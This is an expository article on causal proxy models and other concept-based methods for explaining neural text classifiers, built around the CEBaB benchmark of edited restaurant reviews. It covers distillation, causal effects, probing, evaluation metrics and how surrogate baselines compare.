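# Causal proxy models: explaining neural text classifiers with concept-level surrogates and counterfactual tests

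## Concepts, surrogate models and causal effects

A causal proxy model is a neural network that researchers train to imitate another neural network, so that they can explain the original through the copy. The original is a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes, such as star ratings from one to five. The copy has to match the classifier's output on texts as written, and also the output the classifier would have given if one property of the text had been different, such as the quality of the service in a restaurant review. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) proposed the method in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*. They wanted causal explanations, such as "The waiter was rude, and with a friendly one the model would have given five stars", rather than correlations between the model's internal numbers and service quality.

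### From a review to a row of scores

A neural text classifier cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these lists step by step and mixes information between tokens. The intermediate lists are the network's hidden states. Anyone who has the network's files can print out every one of them, but the numbers come without labels. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities:

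$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

A classifier that predicts one- to five-star ratings outputs five scores that add up to 1. The target model, $N$, is the trained classifier to be explained, and $N(x)$ is its row of scores for a text $x$.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of edited restaurant reviews, illustrates its data with a toy example: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Of the four concepts describing this review, food and ambiance are positive, service is negative, and noise is unknown because the text does not mention it. The overall rating is four stars.

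A concept is a named property of a text with a few possible values. Different wordings can express the same value. "Rude", "ignored us for forty minutes" and "never came back with the bill" have no word in common, but each makes the service negative. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) make the same point about political journalism in *CausaLM*. If a politician's name is deleted from an article, a classifier can probably still work out from the rest who the article is about. They also concede that it is not always clear which concepts generate a text. Somebody has to choose the concepts, and the list for restaurant reviews does not include price.

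### Copying a model by its output scores

A surrogate is a second model trained to imitate the target model in order to explain it. The training technique, distillation, is older than this use of it. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces it to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 fitted a small model to the predictions of a large collection of models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed it further in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The aim was to produce a small model that takes less compute to run.

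Distillation trains the copy on the whole row of scores, where ordinary training uses only the correct class. Hinton and his co-authors give the example of a picture of a BMW. An image classifier may assign "garbage truck" a very small probability, but it will assign "carrot" a far smaller one, and the ratio between these two wrong answers carries information about how the classifier generalises. Because such probabilities often lie close to zero, they divide every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. A high temperature flattens the row and makes the small differences count. The copy then learns by reducing the cross-entropy

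$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

where $p$ is the original's flattened row and $q$ is the copy's, both at the same temperature. The loss is smallest when the two rows agree.

The technique can transfer much of what a large network has learned to a smaller one. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained only on the correct labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's flattened scores, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every image of a 3 from the material used for copying. After they corrected a single number in the copy, its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set, even though it had been trained on none.

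A surrogate can match its target model on ordinary texts and still explain it wrongly. Suppose that in some collection of reviews, good food and good service always occur together. A target model that responds only to the food and a surrogate that responds only to the service will agree on every review in the collection. But if only the food changed, the surrogate would wrongly predict that the target's output stays the same. Defining the correct prediction requires a model of how reviews come about.

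### The path from the dinner to the model's output

Wu and colleagues describe that process as a graph of causes. It begins with $U$, the diner's experience of the restaurant. Arrows run from $U$ to the four concepts, and from each concept to the text $X$. A further arrow runs into $X$ from $V$, which covers everything about the writing that the concepts leave open. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, name style, syntax and length as examples. A last arrow runs from the text to the model's output. A structural causal model adds equations to such a graph, one for each thing that has causes inside it:

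$$(C_1, \dots, C_4) = h(U), \qquad X = g(C_1, \dots, C_4, V), \qquad \text{output} = N(X)$$

$U$ and $V$ are outside factors, which the equations take as given.

In this chain, the analyst has the network and therefore knows the full step from input to output. The step from concepts to input, here the function $g$ by which a person turns a dinner into sentences, is a natural process that nobody can write down. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) make this observation about images in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, and it also applies to text.

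Gat and colleagues draw the diner's own star rating as a separate variable, which the concepts also affect. An explanation of the target model concerns $N(X)$, whether or not that output matches the diner's rating.

An intervention sets one variable directly and cuts it off from its usual causes. In Judea Pearl's notation, $do(C_{\text{food}} = -)$ makes the food bad regardless of what $U$ would have produced and leaves everything that does not depend on the food unchanged. Conditioning on the observation $C_{\text{food}} = -$ instead selects the reviews in which the food was bad, and restaurants with bad food may well have bad service too.

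Service is then a confounder. In general, a confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so creates a correlation between them beyond any real effect. Here, food and service vary together because they share an origin in $U$, and both leave traces in the text. In an invented example, a model responds only to service and gives 4.5 stars when it is good and 2 when it is bad. Service is good in 80 percent of the reviews that praise the food and in 30 percent of those that complain about it. The model's average rating is then 4.0 stars for reviews with good food and 2.75 for reviews with bad food. The gap of 1.25 stars looks like an effect of food, but changing the food while leaving the service alone would not change the model's rating.

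Goyal and colleagues produced this error in an experiment. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90 percent of the horizontal bars in red and 90 percent of the vertical bars in green. Given enough training images, the network learned to ignore colour, and its prediction stayed the same when the researchers changed only a bar's colour. TCAV, an explanation method that looks for directions in the hidden states that correspond to concepts, still gave colour an importance of 1.0, although it had correctly given zero on a balanced set of images.

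A mediator lies on the path between cause and outcome. The text is a mediator between food and the model's output, and the concepts mediate between the dinner and the text. Concepts can also mediate for one another. In an example from Gat and colleagues, a patient's cough can cause a sore throat, and both affect how the patient describes the illness. The direct effect of the cough on a model that processes the description is the effect with the sore throat held fixed. The total effect also includes the cough's effect through the sore throat. Loud music might similarly spoil a restaurant's ambiance, but the restaurant graph has no arrows between concepts, so its direct and total effects are the same. This simplification lets an analyst change one concept while holding the other three fixed.

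### Why finding a concept in the hidden states is not enough

Because the hidden states can be inspected, researchers can look for the concept inside the network, usually with a probe. They freeze the network, run many texts through it, record the hidden states at some layer and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the concept from them. If the probe predicts service quality well, then service quality is decodable from that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, treats this as a correlational finding. A layer can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

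In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built a test case around a property they knew was useless for the task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from these models with about 80 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and did about equally well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy for one type of model fell from 82 to 61 percent.

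In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted the information a probe had found and measured how well BERT, a widely studied language model, could still predict words. For each property, they trained a linear probe, removed the directions in the hidden states that it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat the best constant guess. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy from 94 to 12 percent. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 56 percent, so the part-of-speech information did matter. A probe could also detect the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for the constant guess. Yet deleting phrase boundaries did not reduce BERT's accuracy when the word to be predicted was visible in the input, and reduced it by a little under one percentage point when the word was hidden.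 Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with how much BERT's word prediction worsened after the deletion.

More recent experiments suggest that probes pick up a mixture of information the model relies on and information it uses little or not at all. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke its direction down into features, using a tool that splits a hidden state into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Removing features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 to 27 percent of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. Probes can also miss information that the model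 uses. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) identifies hidden states in the middle layers that change the answer when researchers swap them, although probes recover little about the count from them. Finding out whether a model uses a piece of information therefore requires changing that information and observing the output.

### Why the counterfactual text is missing

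To change the food in the running example and watch the output, an analyst needs the review that the same diner would have written after a bad lobster. No such review exists. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the general difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference. Take a unit $u$, which can undergo either a treatment $t$ or a control condition $c$. The effect of the treatment is

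$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

the difference between the outcome under treatment and the outcome under control. Nobody can observe both on the same unit. A pupil spends fourth grade either in a new arithmetic programme or in the standard one, and the other test score never comes into being.

Holland's second example is a light switch. Flicking it on and off shows what the switch does only if we assume that the room behaves the same way from one moment to the next. Holland calls reliance on such assumptions the scientific solution. The statistical solution estimates an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit. Some units receive the treatment, others receive the control, and the difference between the group averages is the estimate. Both solutions depend on assumptions that no one can fully test.

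A trained network's weights are fixed, so the same text always yields the same scores, and an analyst with two texts can easily compute the difference between their outputs. But Wu and colleagues point out that the fundamental problem of causal inference remains, because one of the two texts is missing. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) give a medical example in the survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*. A classifier predicts diagnoses from clinical notes, and its developers suspect that it relies on each hospital's style of writing. To test this, they would need a note as it would have been written at a different hospital, with the diagnosis unchanged.

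Researchers can use an approximate counterfactual, a text that stands in for the one they can't observe. For the lobster review, Abraham and colleagues offer "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", with two stars. This is a sensible guess that changes as little as possible, but the real diner might have responded to a terrible lobster and a rude waiter with three furious paragraphs that left out the decor. Any errors in the approximate text carry over into measurements that use it.

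### The individual concept effect and its average

With the missing text written as $x^{C \leftarrow c'}$, meaning the text that would have existed had concept $C$ taken the value $c'$, the individual concept effect is a subtraction:

$$\text{ICaCE}_N(x, C \leftarrow c') = N(x^{C \leftarrow c'}) - N(x)$$

The abbreviation stands for individual causal concept effect. The definition in *CEBaB* is slightly looser. It fixes the dinner $u$ but not the manner of writing, so its first term is an expected value over the different reviews that could have come out of the same dinner:

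$$\mathbb{E}\left[N(X) \mid do(C = c',\, U = u)\right] - N(x)$$

Wu and colleagues also fix the writing conditions $v$, which leaves only one possible text. In practice, Abraham and colleagues replace the expected value with the model's output on a single edited review.

The following example uses invented numbers to show what a target model might output for the lobster review before and after it is edited to say the food was bad.

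| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Food turned bad | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Individual effect | +0.18 | +0.37 | −0.05 | −0.37 | −0.13 |

The effect is a row of five numbers, which add up to zero because both rows of probabilities add up to 1. Probability has moved from four and five stars down to one and two. The average rating implied by the scores falls by 1.36 stars, from 3.63 to 2.27. In *CausaLM*, Feder and colleagues measure the size of an effect by adding up the absolute values of such differences, although they apply this to averages over many texts. Here the sum would be 1.10 out of a possible 2, but it doesn't show whether the rating went up or down.

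The average concept effect, which Goyal and colleagues introduced as the causal concept effect, compares two interventions across all dinners and all ways of writing about them:

$$\text{CaCE}_N(C, c, c') = \mathbb{E}\left[N(X) \mid do(C = c')\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[N(X) \mid do(C = c)\right]$$

The average effect is estimated as the mean of the individual effects over a set of text pairs that differ only in this concept. It describes the model's general tendencies, such as whether bad food usually lowers its ratings. But if loud music raised the scores of bar reviews and lowered the scores of anniversary dinner reviews, the two effects could cancel, and noise would appear to have no effect. Abraham and colleagues define a third quantity, the absolute effect, which averages the size of the effect over all pairs of values a concept can take. It takes absolute values only after averaging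 over texts, so it would also miss these opposing effects. They base their evaluation on individual effects because they consider the most practical question to be why a model gave a particular output for an actual input.

### In what sense the surrogates are symbolic

A surrogate has to predict the bottom row of the table without the text behind the middle row. Its input is the original review, or that review's concept labels, plus a short instruction such as "food ← negative". The instruction is symbolic, meaning that it names a concept and a value in a form a person can read. Surrogates differ greatly in how they process it.

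The simplest surrogates use only concept labels. Abraham and colleagues fit a logistic regression, a weighted sum of the labels passed through a softmax-like function, to the target model's scores. For the lobster review, the regression takes the labels (positive, positive, negative, unknown) for food, ambiance, service and noise, then the same labels with food set to negative. The difference between the two outputs is the predicted effect. Any two reviews with the same labels receive the same prediction, even if their wording differs.

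A causal proxy model is a neural network that processes the full text, and its hidden states are lists of numbers like those of the target model. Only its controls are symbolic. An analyst requests a concept change either by adding a special token to the review or by replacing part of a hidden state. The analyst can read the request and the predicted change in scores, but a neural network still performs the computation between them.

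## How edited restaurant reviews measure a concept's effect

A surrogate may predict that bad food would lower a review's rating by 1.36 stars. Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark) to test such predictions. It contains restaurant reviews, each in several versions that differ in one concept at a time. An analyst can measure the individual concept effect by comparing two versions, then check the surrogate's prediction against it.

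### From 2,299 reviews to 15,089 texts

The collection starts from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable. In the first round, 183 crowdworkers earned 25 cents per text for rewriting a review to be positive, negative, or give no opinion about one specified concept. They had to leave everything else unchanged. Removing the mention of food from the lobster review leaves "Excellent decor, but rude waiter" and lowers the rating from four stars to three. Making the waiter friendly instead raises the rating to five.

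Real edits are less tidy than this toy example. One worker, asked to make a review negative about noise, changed the reviewer's complaint about eating in "a HOTEL restaurant" to "an extremely loud restaurant", and the rating fell from three stars to one. Abraham and colleagues counted the characters each edit changed, as a share of the longer of the two versions. The shares cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, so some workers replaced a phrase and others rewrote most of the review.

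Five crowdworkers then judged each concept in each text as positive, negative or impossible to tell, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. A majority label is one that at least three of the five chose. In 99 percent of the edits, the majority label for the edited concept matched the edit's goal, and 88 percent of all texts received a majority star rating. The 99 percent figure covers only the concept the worker meant to change, so it does not rule out accidental changes elsewhere.

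The benchmark's basic unit is the edit pair, two texts that come from the same original review and differ in the label of a single concept. Neither text has to be the original, so the version with terrible lobster and the version with no lobster also form a pair. The benchmark contains 9,768 pairs, of which 3,505 differ in the food label.

The pairs show how much each concept affects human ratings and a model's predictions. The table gives the average change in stars when a concept goes from negative to positive, first for the crowdworkers and then for a BERT model that Abraham and colleagues trained to predict the rating.

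| Concept | Readers' rating | BERT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

The order is the same in both columns, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that the model has captured the real effects. But edits to service change BERT's ratings by almost half a star more than they change readers' ratings. An explanation that matched the readers' column exactly would therefore be wrong about BERT.

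All versions of a review go into the same part of the data, so no model is tested on an edited version of a review it was trained on. If any version lacks a majority star rating, the whole group goes into the training set, so every test text has a majority rating. The same crowdworker could still contribute to both the training and test sets, and a model might recognise their style. A RoBERTa model, a close relative of BERT, correctly identified the author of a text from among the ten most productive workers 14 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

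The training set has an inclusive form, which contains all 11,728 original and edited texts, and an exclusive form, which contains one text from each group, or 1,755. A classifier trained on both the four-star review with the excellent lobster and the two-star review with the terrible lobster could learn the effect of food directly from the contrast. Ordinary reviews don't come in such pairs, so Abraham and colleagues trained their target models on the exclusive set. None of the explanation methods they compared used the edited training texts either.

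### Three distances between a true and a predicted effect

Let $e$ be the measured effect for one edit pair and $\hat e$ the effect that an explanation method predicts from the first text and the requested change. The effect error is the average distance between the two over all pairs in a test set $D$:

$$\text{effect error} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \text{Dist}(e, \hat e)$$

Both $e$ and $\hat e$ are rows of five numbers, so each has a length, written $\lVert e \rVert$, and a direction. Abraham and colleagues report three distances:

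$$\text{L2} = \lVert e-\hat e\rVert, \qquad \text{cosine} = 1-\frac{e\cdot\hat e}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert\hat e\rVert}, \qquad \text{norm difference} = \bigl|\,\lVert e\rVert-\lVert\hat e\rVert\,\bigr|$$

Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two rows. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. The norm difference compares only their lengths, and L2 distance depends on both. Lower is better for all three.

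In the invented lobster example, turning the food bad changed the five scores by +0.18, +0.37, −0.05, −0.37 and −0.13. As a vector, these changes have a length of about 0.571. An explanation that predicts exactly half of each change would move probability between the right classes, but it would imply a fall of 0.68 stars instead of the true 1.36. Its cosine distance would be 0, and its L2 distance and norm difference would both be about 0.285. Another explanation might get the size of every change right but the sign wrong, implying that bad food raises the rating. Its norm difference would be a perfect 0, but its cosine distance would be 2 and its L2 distance 1.141.

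An explanation that predicts no change has no direction, so its cosine distance is undefined. Its L2 distance and norm difference both equal the length of the true effect, which is 0.571 here. An L2 score is therefore hard to judge without knowing how large the true effects are.

### Estimating an effect without a second text

Several older methods avoid the missing counterfactual text by working on the hidden states. CausaLM, the method of Feder and colleagues, trains a second copy of the language model to forget a concept. The copy continues with BERT's original training tasks, such as filling in hidden words, while two small classifiers read its hidden states. One tries to detect the concept under study, say food, and the other a control concept that tends to vary with it, say service. Training adjusts the copy so that the service classifier succeeds and the food classifier fails:

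$$L = L_{\text{language}} + L_{\text{service}} - \lambda L_{\text{food}}$$

Because of the minus sign, the copy's training loss falls when the food classifier makes mistakes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The control concept is needed because removing everything correlated with food would also remove information about service. A new rating classifier is then trained on the altered hidden states. The estimated effect of food on a review is this classifier's output minus the target model's output.

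Iterative nullspace projection deletes a concept from the hidden states by geometry, with no retraining of the language model. It is the procedure that Elazar and colleagues used when they removed parts of speech from BERT. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced it as a way to remove information such as gender. A linear classifier learns to predict the concept from a hidden state $h$ by means of a weight vector $w$. The method then subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $w$:

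$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Now $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every text, so this classifier can no longer tell the texts apart. The method is named after the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which it gives zero. Other directions may still carry the concept, so further rounds remove those too. The estimated effect is the rating classifier's output on the projected state minus its output on the original state.

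Nullspace projection doesn't fully remove a concept, and it may remove other information too. Ravfogel and colleagues found that after 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85 percent. A rating classifier with nonlinear layers could likewise keep using a concept that linear classifiers no longer detect. Each extra round also removes another direction, which may carry other information. Abraham and colleagues ran ten rounds on the reviews, although linear classifiers were already at chance after four or five. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection removes gender from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds do, and changes the similarities between other words less. Nullspace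 projection also has no control concept, which Feder and colleagues say makes it prone to overestimating effects, because the deleted directions can include a confounder.

CausaLM and nullspace projection can only remove a concept. Both are designed to produce a hidden state that doesn't indicate whether the food was good, bad or unmentioned. That state resembles a review with no opinion on the food, and neither method specifies what to add to make the food bad. For the lobster review, both therefore give the same estimate for "food ← unknown" as for "food ← negative". Yet removing a positive opinion of the food lowers human readers' ratings by an average of 1.02 stars, while making it negative lowers them by 1.84. If a review never mentioned the food, removing the concept should change nothing, even when the requested edit is to make the food excellent.

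TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to a small step in a concept's direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed it for images. To test whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, they collect striped images and random ones, and train a linear classifier to separate their hidden states at some layer. The vector perpendicular to the boundary, $v$, points towards "striped". The sensitivity of class $k$ is the rate at which its logit $z_k$ grows as the hidden state moves along $v$:

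$$S_k(x) = \nabla z_k(h)\cdot v$$

The original TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this number is positive. Since any set of images produces some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random images, and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from one half. Abraham and colleagues needed a prediction for each review, so they used the sensitivities of all five classes directly and mapped them to the range from −1 to 1. TCAV does not require retraining the target model, but a slope at one point poorly predicts the effect of a change as large as replacing good food with bad.

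### Borrowing another diner's review

As a much simpler baseline, Abraham and colleagues predicted the review's concept labels with a separate classifier, changed the label in question, and drew another original review with the resulting combination of labels. If the lobster review's food label is changed to bad, the drawn review could be a stranger's complaint about a dry steak and a surly waiter in a beautiful room. The estimated effect is the target model's output on this review minus its output on the lobster review. The two reviews are by different people, often about different restaurants, and may have almost no words in common.

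The table shows the results for BERT as a five-star classifier, averaged over five training runs. "Group averages" compares the model's average output on reviews with one value of the concept to its average on reviews with the other, so the difference can include the effects of confounders. ConceptSHAP divides the output among the concepts by comparing different subsets of them. The S-Learner is the regression on concept labels. The method in the first row ignores the review and subtracts one random set of probabilities from another.

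| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random rows | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Group averages | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Nullspace projection | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Label-matched review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

The borrowed review is clearly best on the norm difference and roughly level with nullspace projection on cosine. Abraham and colleagues call it the best method at capturing both direction and magnitude, and present the result as a reason to develop better explanation methods. But on L2, the S-Learner scores better than the borrowed review, and three other methods score within 0.01 of it.

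Part of the gap comes from differences in the methods' inputs. The label-matched review and the S-Learner use the requested value and predicted labels for all four concepts. CausaLM, TCAV and ConceptSHAP receive neither, and they cannot represent some of the changes in the test. Nullspace projection has the same limitations but still does well on cosine distance for BERT. For GPT-2, however, its cosine distance is 1.00, no better than the random rows.

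Abraham and colleagues leave the cause of TCAV's cosine of 1.00 open, but it is likely the way they adapted the method. They trained its concept vector to separate reviews that express an opinion on the food, good or bad, from reviews that express none. The vector therefore points towards "has an opinion on the food", and a step in that direction should be no more likely to raise the rating than to lower it. Nullspace projection, by contrast, removes the concept as it appears in the review. Removing praise should lower the rating and removing a complaint should raise it, so the estimated effect can have the right sign without anyone specifying it.

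TCAV has an L2 distance of 0.82 and a norm difference of 0.78, and nullspace projection has 0.80 and 0.73. A method that predicted very small changes would also get two similar numbers, because both distances would approach the length of the true effect. If that is what happened here, a method that predicted no change would have an L2 distance of about 0.8, and the label-matched review does no better. The results for classifiers with only two classes, positive and negative, are consistent with this explanation, since TCAV ties with the S-Learner on L2 there, at 0.31, although TCAV's cosine is still 1.00.

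Confounding may be a smaller problem here than variation in a concept's effect between reviews. Wu and colleagues later removed the confounding by averaging the measured effect of each concept change over human-edited training pairs, then predicted that average for every review. For BERT, this method scored 0.80, 0.69 and 0.64 on L2, cosine and norm difference, against 0.82, 0.72 and 0.62 for the confounded group averages. Even an unconfounded average predicts the effect on a single review poorly when the same change moves some ratings by two stars and others hardly at all.

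### Why a random review scores well on direction

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues tested an even cruder baseline. It picks a random review from the training set, ignoring its labels, and subtracts the target model's output on the review being explained from its output on the random one. Although the random review contains no information about the requested change, its cosine distance for BERT is 0.53, which is better than the label-matched review's 0.60 in the same experiment and better than every method in the table above. The random review also does better on cosine for the other three target models. For BERT, it does worse on the other distances, with 0.84 against 0.81 on L2 and 0.55 against 0.44 on the norm difference.

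The formulas suggest a reason, though this is an inference that Wu and colleagues did not test. With $x'$ for the edited text and $s$ for the random review, the true and predicted effects are

$$e = N(x') - N(x), \qquad \hat e = N(s) - N(x)$$

The true and predicted effects both subtract $N(x)$. Suppose the model is certain of every rating and gives the original four stars, the edited text two and the random review three. The true effect then moves all the probability from four stars to two, and the predicted effect moves it from four to three. Their cosine distance is exactly 0.5 because they remove the same probability from four stars but add it to different ratings. If the random review also gets two stars, the distance is 0. If it gets four, the predicted effect is close to zero and its direction is arbitrary, so the distance is around 1 on average. When these two cases are about equally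 common, the overall average stays near 0.5. The measured value is 0.53. The two random rows in the earlier table do not subtract $N(x)$, and their cosine distance is 1.00.

Another result from the same appendix fits this account. Wu and colleagues tested a proxy with random weights. It was useless as a classifier, scoring 0.08 out of 1 on F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes. Its cosine distance for BERT was 0.52. Such a network may produce nearly the same row for any text. In the lobster example, a surrogate that always gave every star rating a probability of 0.2 would get a cosine distance of only 0.16, because it too takes probability away from four stars and adds it to one and two.

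It is less clear why the label-matched review does worse than the random one, but the matched review may resemble the original too closely. The two share three of four labels, so the model may often give them the same rating. The subtraction then leaves a short row with an almost arbitrary direction. A random review seldom has this problem, because the star ratings that Abraham and colleagues collected are spread widely enough that two texts drawn at random share a majority rating only about one time in five. The close resemblance would also explain why the matched review does better on the norm difference, since it stays close to the original when the true effect is small.

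Nullspace projection, CausaLM and causal proxy models also subtract $N(x)$, so some of their credit for getting the direction right may come from that subtraction. The cosine distances of causal proxy models should therefore be compared with 0.53, not 1. *LIBERTy* (2026), a later benchmark for concept-based explanations, reports the mean of the three distances, but averaging does not remove the problem. For BERT on the restaurant reviews, a random review would have a mean of 0.64, the same as the S-Learner and better than nullspace projection's 0.71.

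*LIBERTy* also reports order-faithfulness, which tests whether an explanation ranks two concept changes in the order of their true effects. It subtracts one change's measured effect from the other's, does the same for the predicted effects, and checks whether the two differences have the same sign. When both changes apply to the same text, $N(x)$ cancels out of each subtraction, so a random review no longer has an advantage.

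## Surrogates that predict from concept labels alone

The S-Learner predicts from only four concept labels per review, yet for BERT it had the lowest L2 distance of the methods Abraham and colleagues compared. They adapted it from a statistical method for estimating how a treatment's effect differs between groups of people. The S stands for "single", because one model predicts the outcome both with and without the treatment. The surrogate is small enough for an analyst to trace its errors to their causes, and the same causes produce errors in more complex surrogates.

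### Four labels and a regression

A BERT classifier, $B$, predicts the value of one concept at a time from the review followed by the concept's name. A logistic regression, $LR$, then maps the four predicted values to the target model's five scores. Wu and colleagues train the regression to minimise

$$L = \text{CE}\bigl(N(x),\, LR(B(x))\bigr)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy from distillation. To estimate the effect of a concept change, an analyst overwrites one label, runs the regression again and subtracts:

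$$\hat e = LR\bigl(B(x)_{C \leftarrow c'}\bigr) - LR\bigl(B(x)\bigr)$$

Four concepts with three values each allow $3^4 = 81$ combinations, so the surrogate can produce at most 81 different outputs across all possible restaurant reviews.

For BERT, the S-Learner's cosine distance of 0.63 is worse than the random review's 0.53. But the S-Learner benefits less from the subtraction, because the regression's output on the original labels only approximates $N(x)$. A fair benchmark for it therefore lies between 0.53 and 1.00.

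Inside the regression, each label adds a fixed amount to the raw score of each star rating $k$:

$$z_k = b_k + w_{k,\text{food}} + w_{k,\text{service}} + w_{k,\text{ambiance}} + w_{k,\text{noise}}$$

Here $w_{k,\text{service}}$ depends only on the service label. Softmax turns the five raw scores into probabilities. The rule is additive, so bad service contributes the same amount whatever the food was like.

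### When service matters only if the food is good

Suppose a target model responds to service only when the food is good. For simplicity, the model outputs only the probability that a review is favourable, and the only concepts are food and service. The last column shows the best fit of an additive logistic regression when the four kinds of review are equally common.

| Food | Service | Target model | Regression |
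|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Good | Bad | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Bad | Good | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Bad | Bad | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Changing the service to bad lowers the target's output by 0.40 when the food is good and has no effect when the food is bad. The regression underestimates the first effect, predicting a drop of 0.28, and wrongly predicts a drop of 0.12 when the food is bad.

The regression adds its weights in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. On this scale, the target's gap between good and bad service is 2.20 with good food and 0 with bad food. The regression has only one weight for service, so its gap is the same for both, and the best compromise is 1.44. Its two predicted effects on probability differ only because equal steps in log-odds become smaller steps in probability near 0 and 1, and the regression cannot adjust this conversion to fit the target.

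The compromise also depends on the mix of reviews. If nine reviews in ten report good food, the predicted drop for those reviews becomes 0.38, close to the true 0.40, but the false drop for reviews that report bad food grows to 0.15. The surrogate then matches the target better on average but explains the rarer reviews less well.

One extra weight for the combination of good food and good service would fit all four rows exactly. For the restaurant concepts, a table with a row for each of the 81 combinations could represent any rule based on the labels. But the exclusive training set contains 1,755 texts, an average of about 22 per row, and rare combinations would have far fewer.

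### Where the S-Learner's errors come from

Wu and colleagues trained the S-Learner with and without human-edited reviews. The table gives its effect errors for four target models, including an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time.

| Target model | Edited reviews in training | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
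| BERT | Yes | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| RoBERTa | No | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa | Yes | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| GPT-2 | No | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| GPT-2 | Yes | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| LSTM | No | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | Yes | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The lower errors for GPT-2 probably reflect smaller effects in GPT-2 itself. TCAV, whose predicted changes seem very small, has an L2 distance of 0.68 for GPT-2 and 0.82 for BERT. Relative to TCAV's distances, the S-Learner does about equally well on both models.

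The edited reviews barely helped the S-Learner. Wu and colleagues conclude that their own neural proxies, which also train on edited reviews, probably have much lower errors because of the explicit training on concept changes rather than the extra data. But the S-Learner is a weak test of this. A regression with so few weights may gain little from more data of any kind. Wu and colleagues also added the edited reviews as ordinary training examples, so the regression never had to match the difference between two versions of a review.

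The surrogate's remaining error can come from wrong concept labels, missing concepts, or a rule that is too simple. On the test set, the concept classifier has an F1 score of 0.87. F1 differs from accuracy, but a classifier with 87 percent accuracy and independent mistakes would get all four labels right for only 57 percent of reviews. The new value is always correct because the analyst supplies it, but the old value may be wrong. If $B$ has mistakenly labelled friendly service as negative, the request "service ← negative" changes nothing, and the predicted effect is zero.

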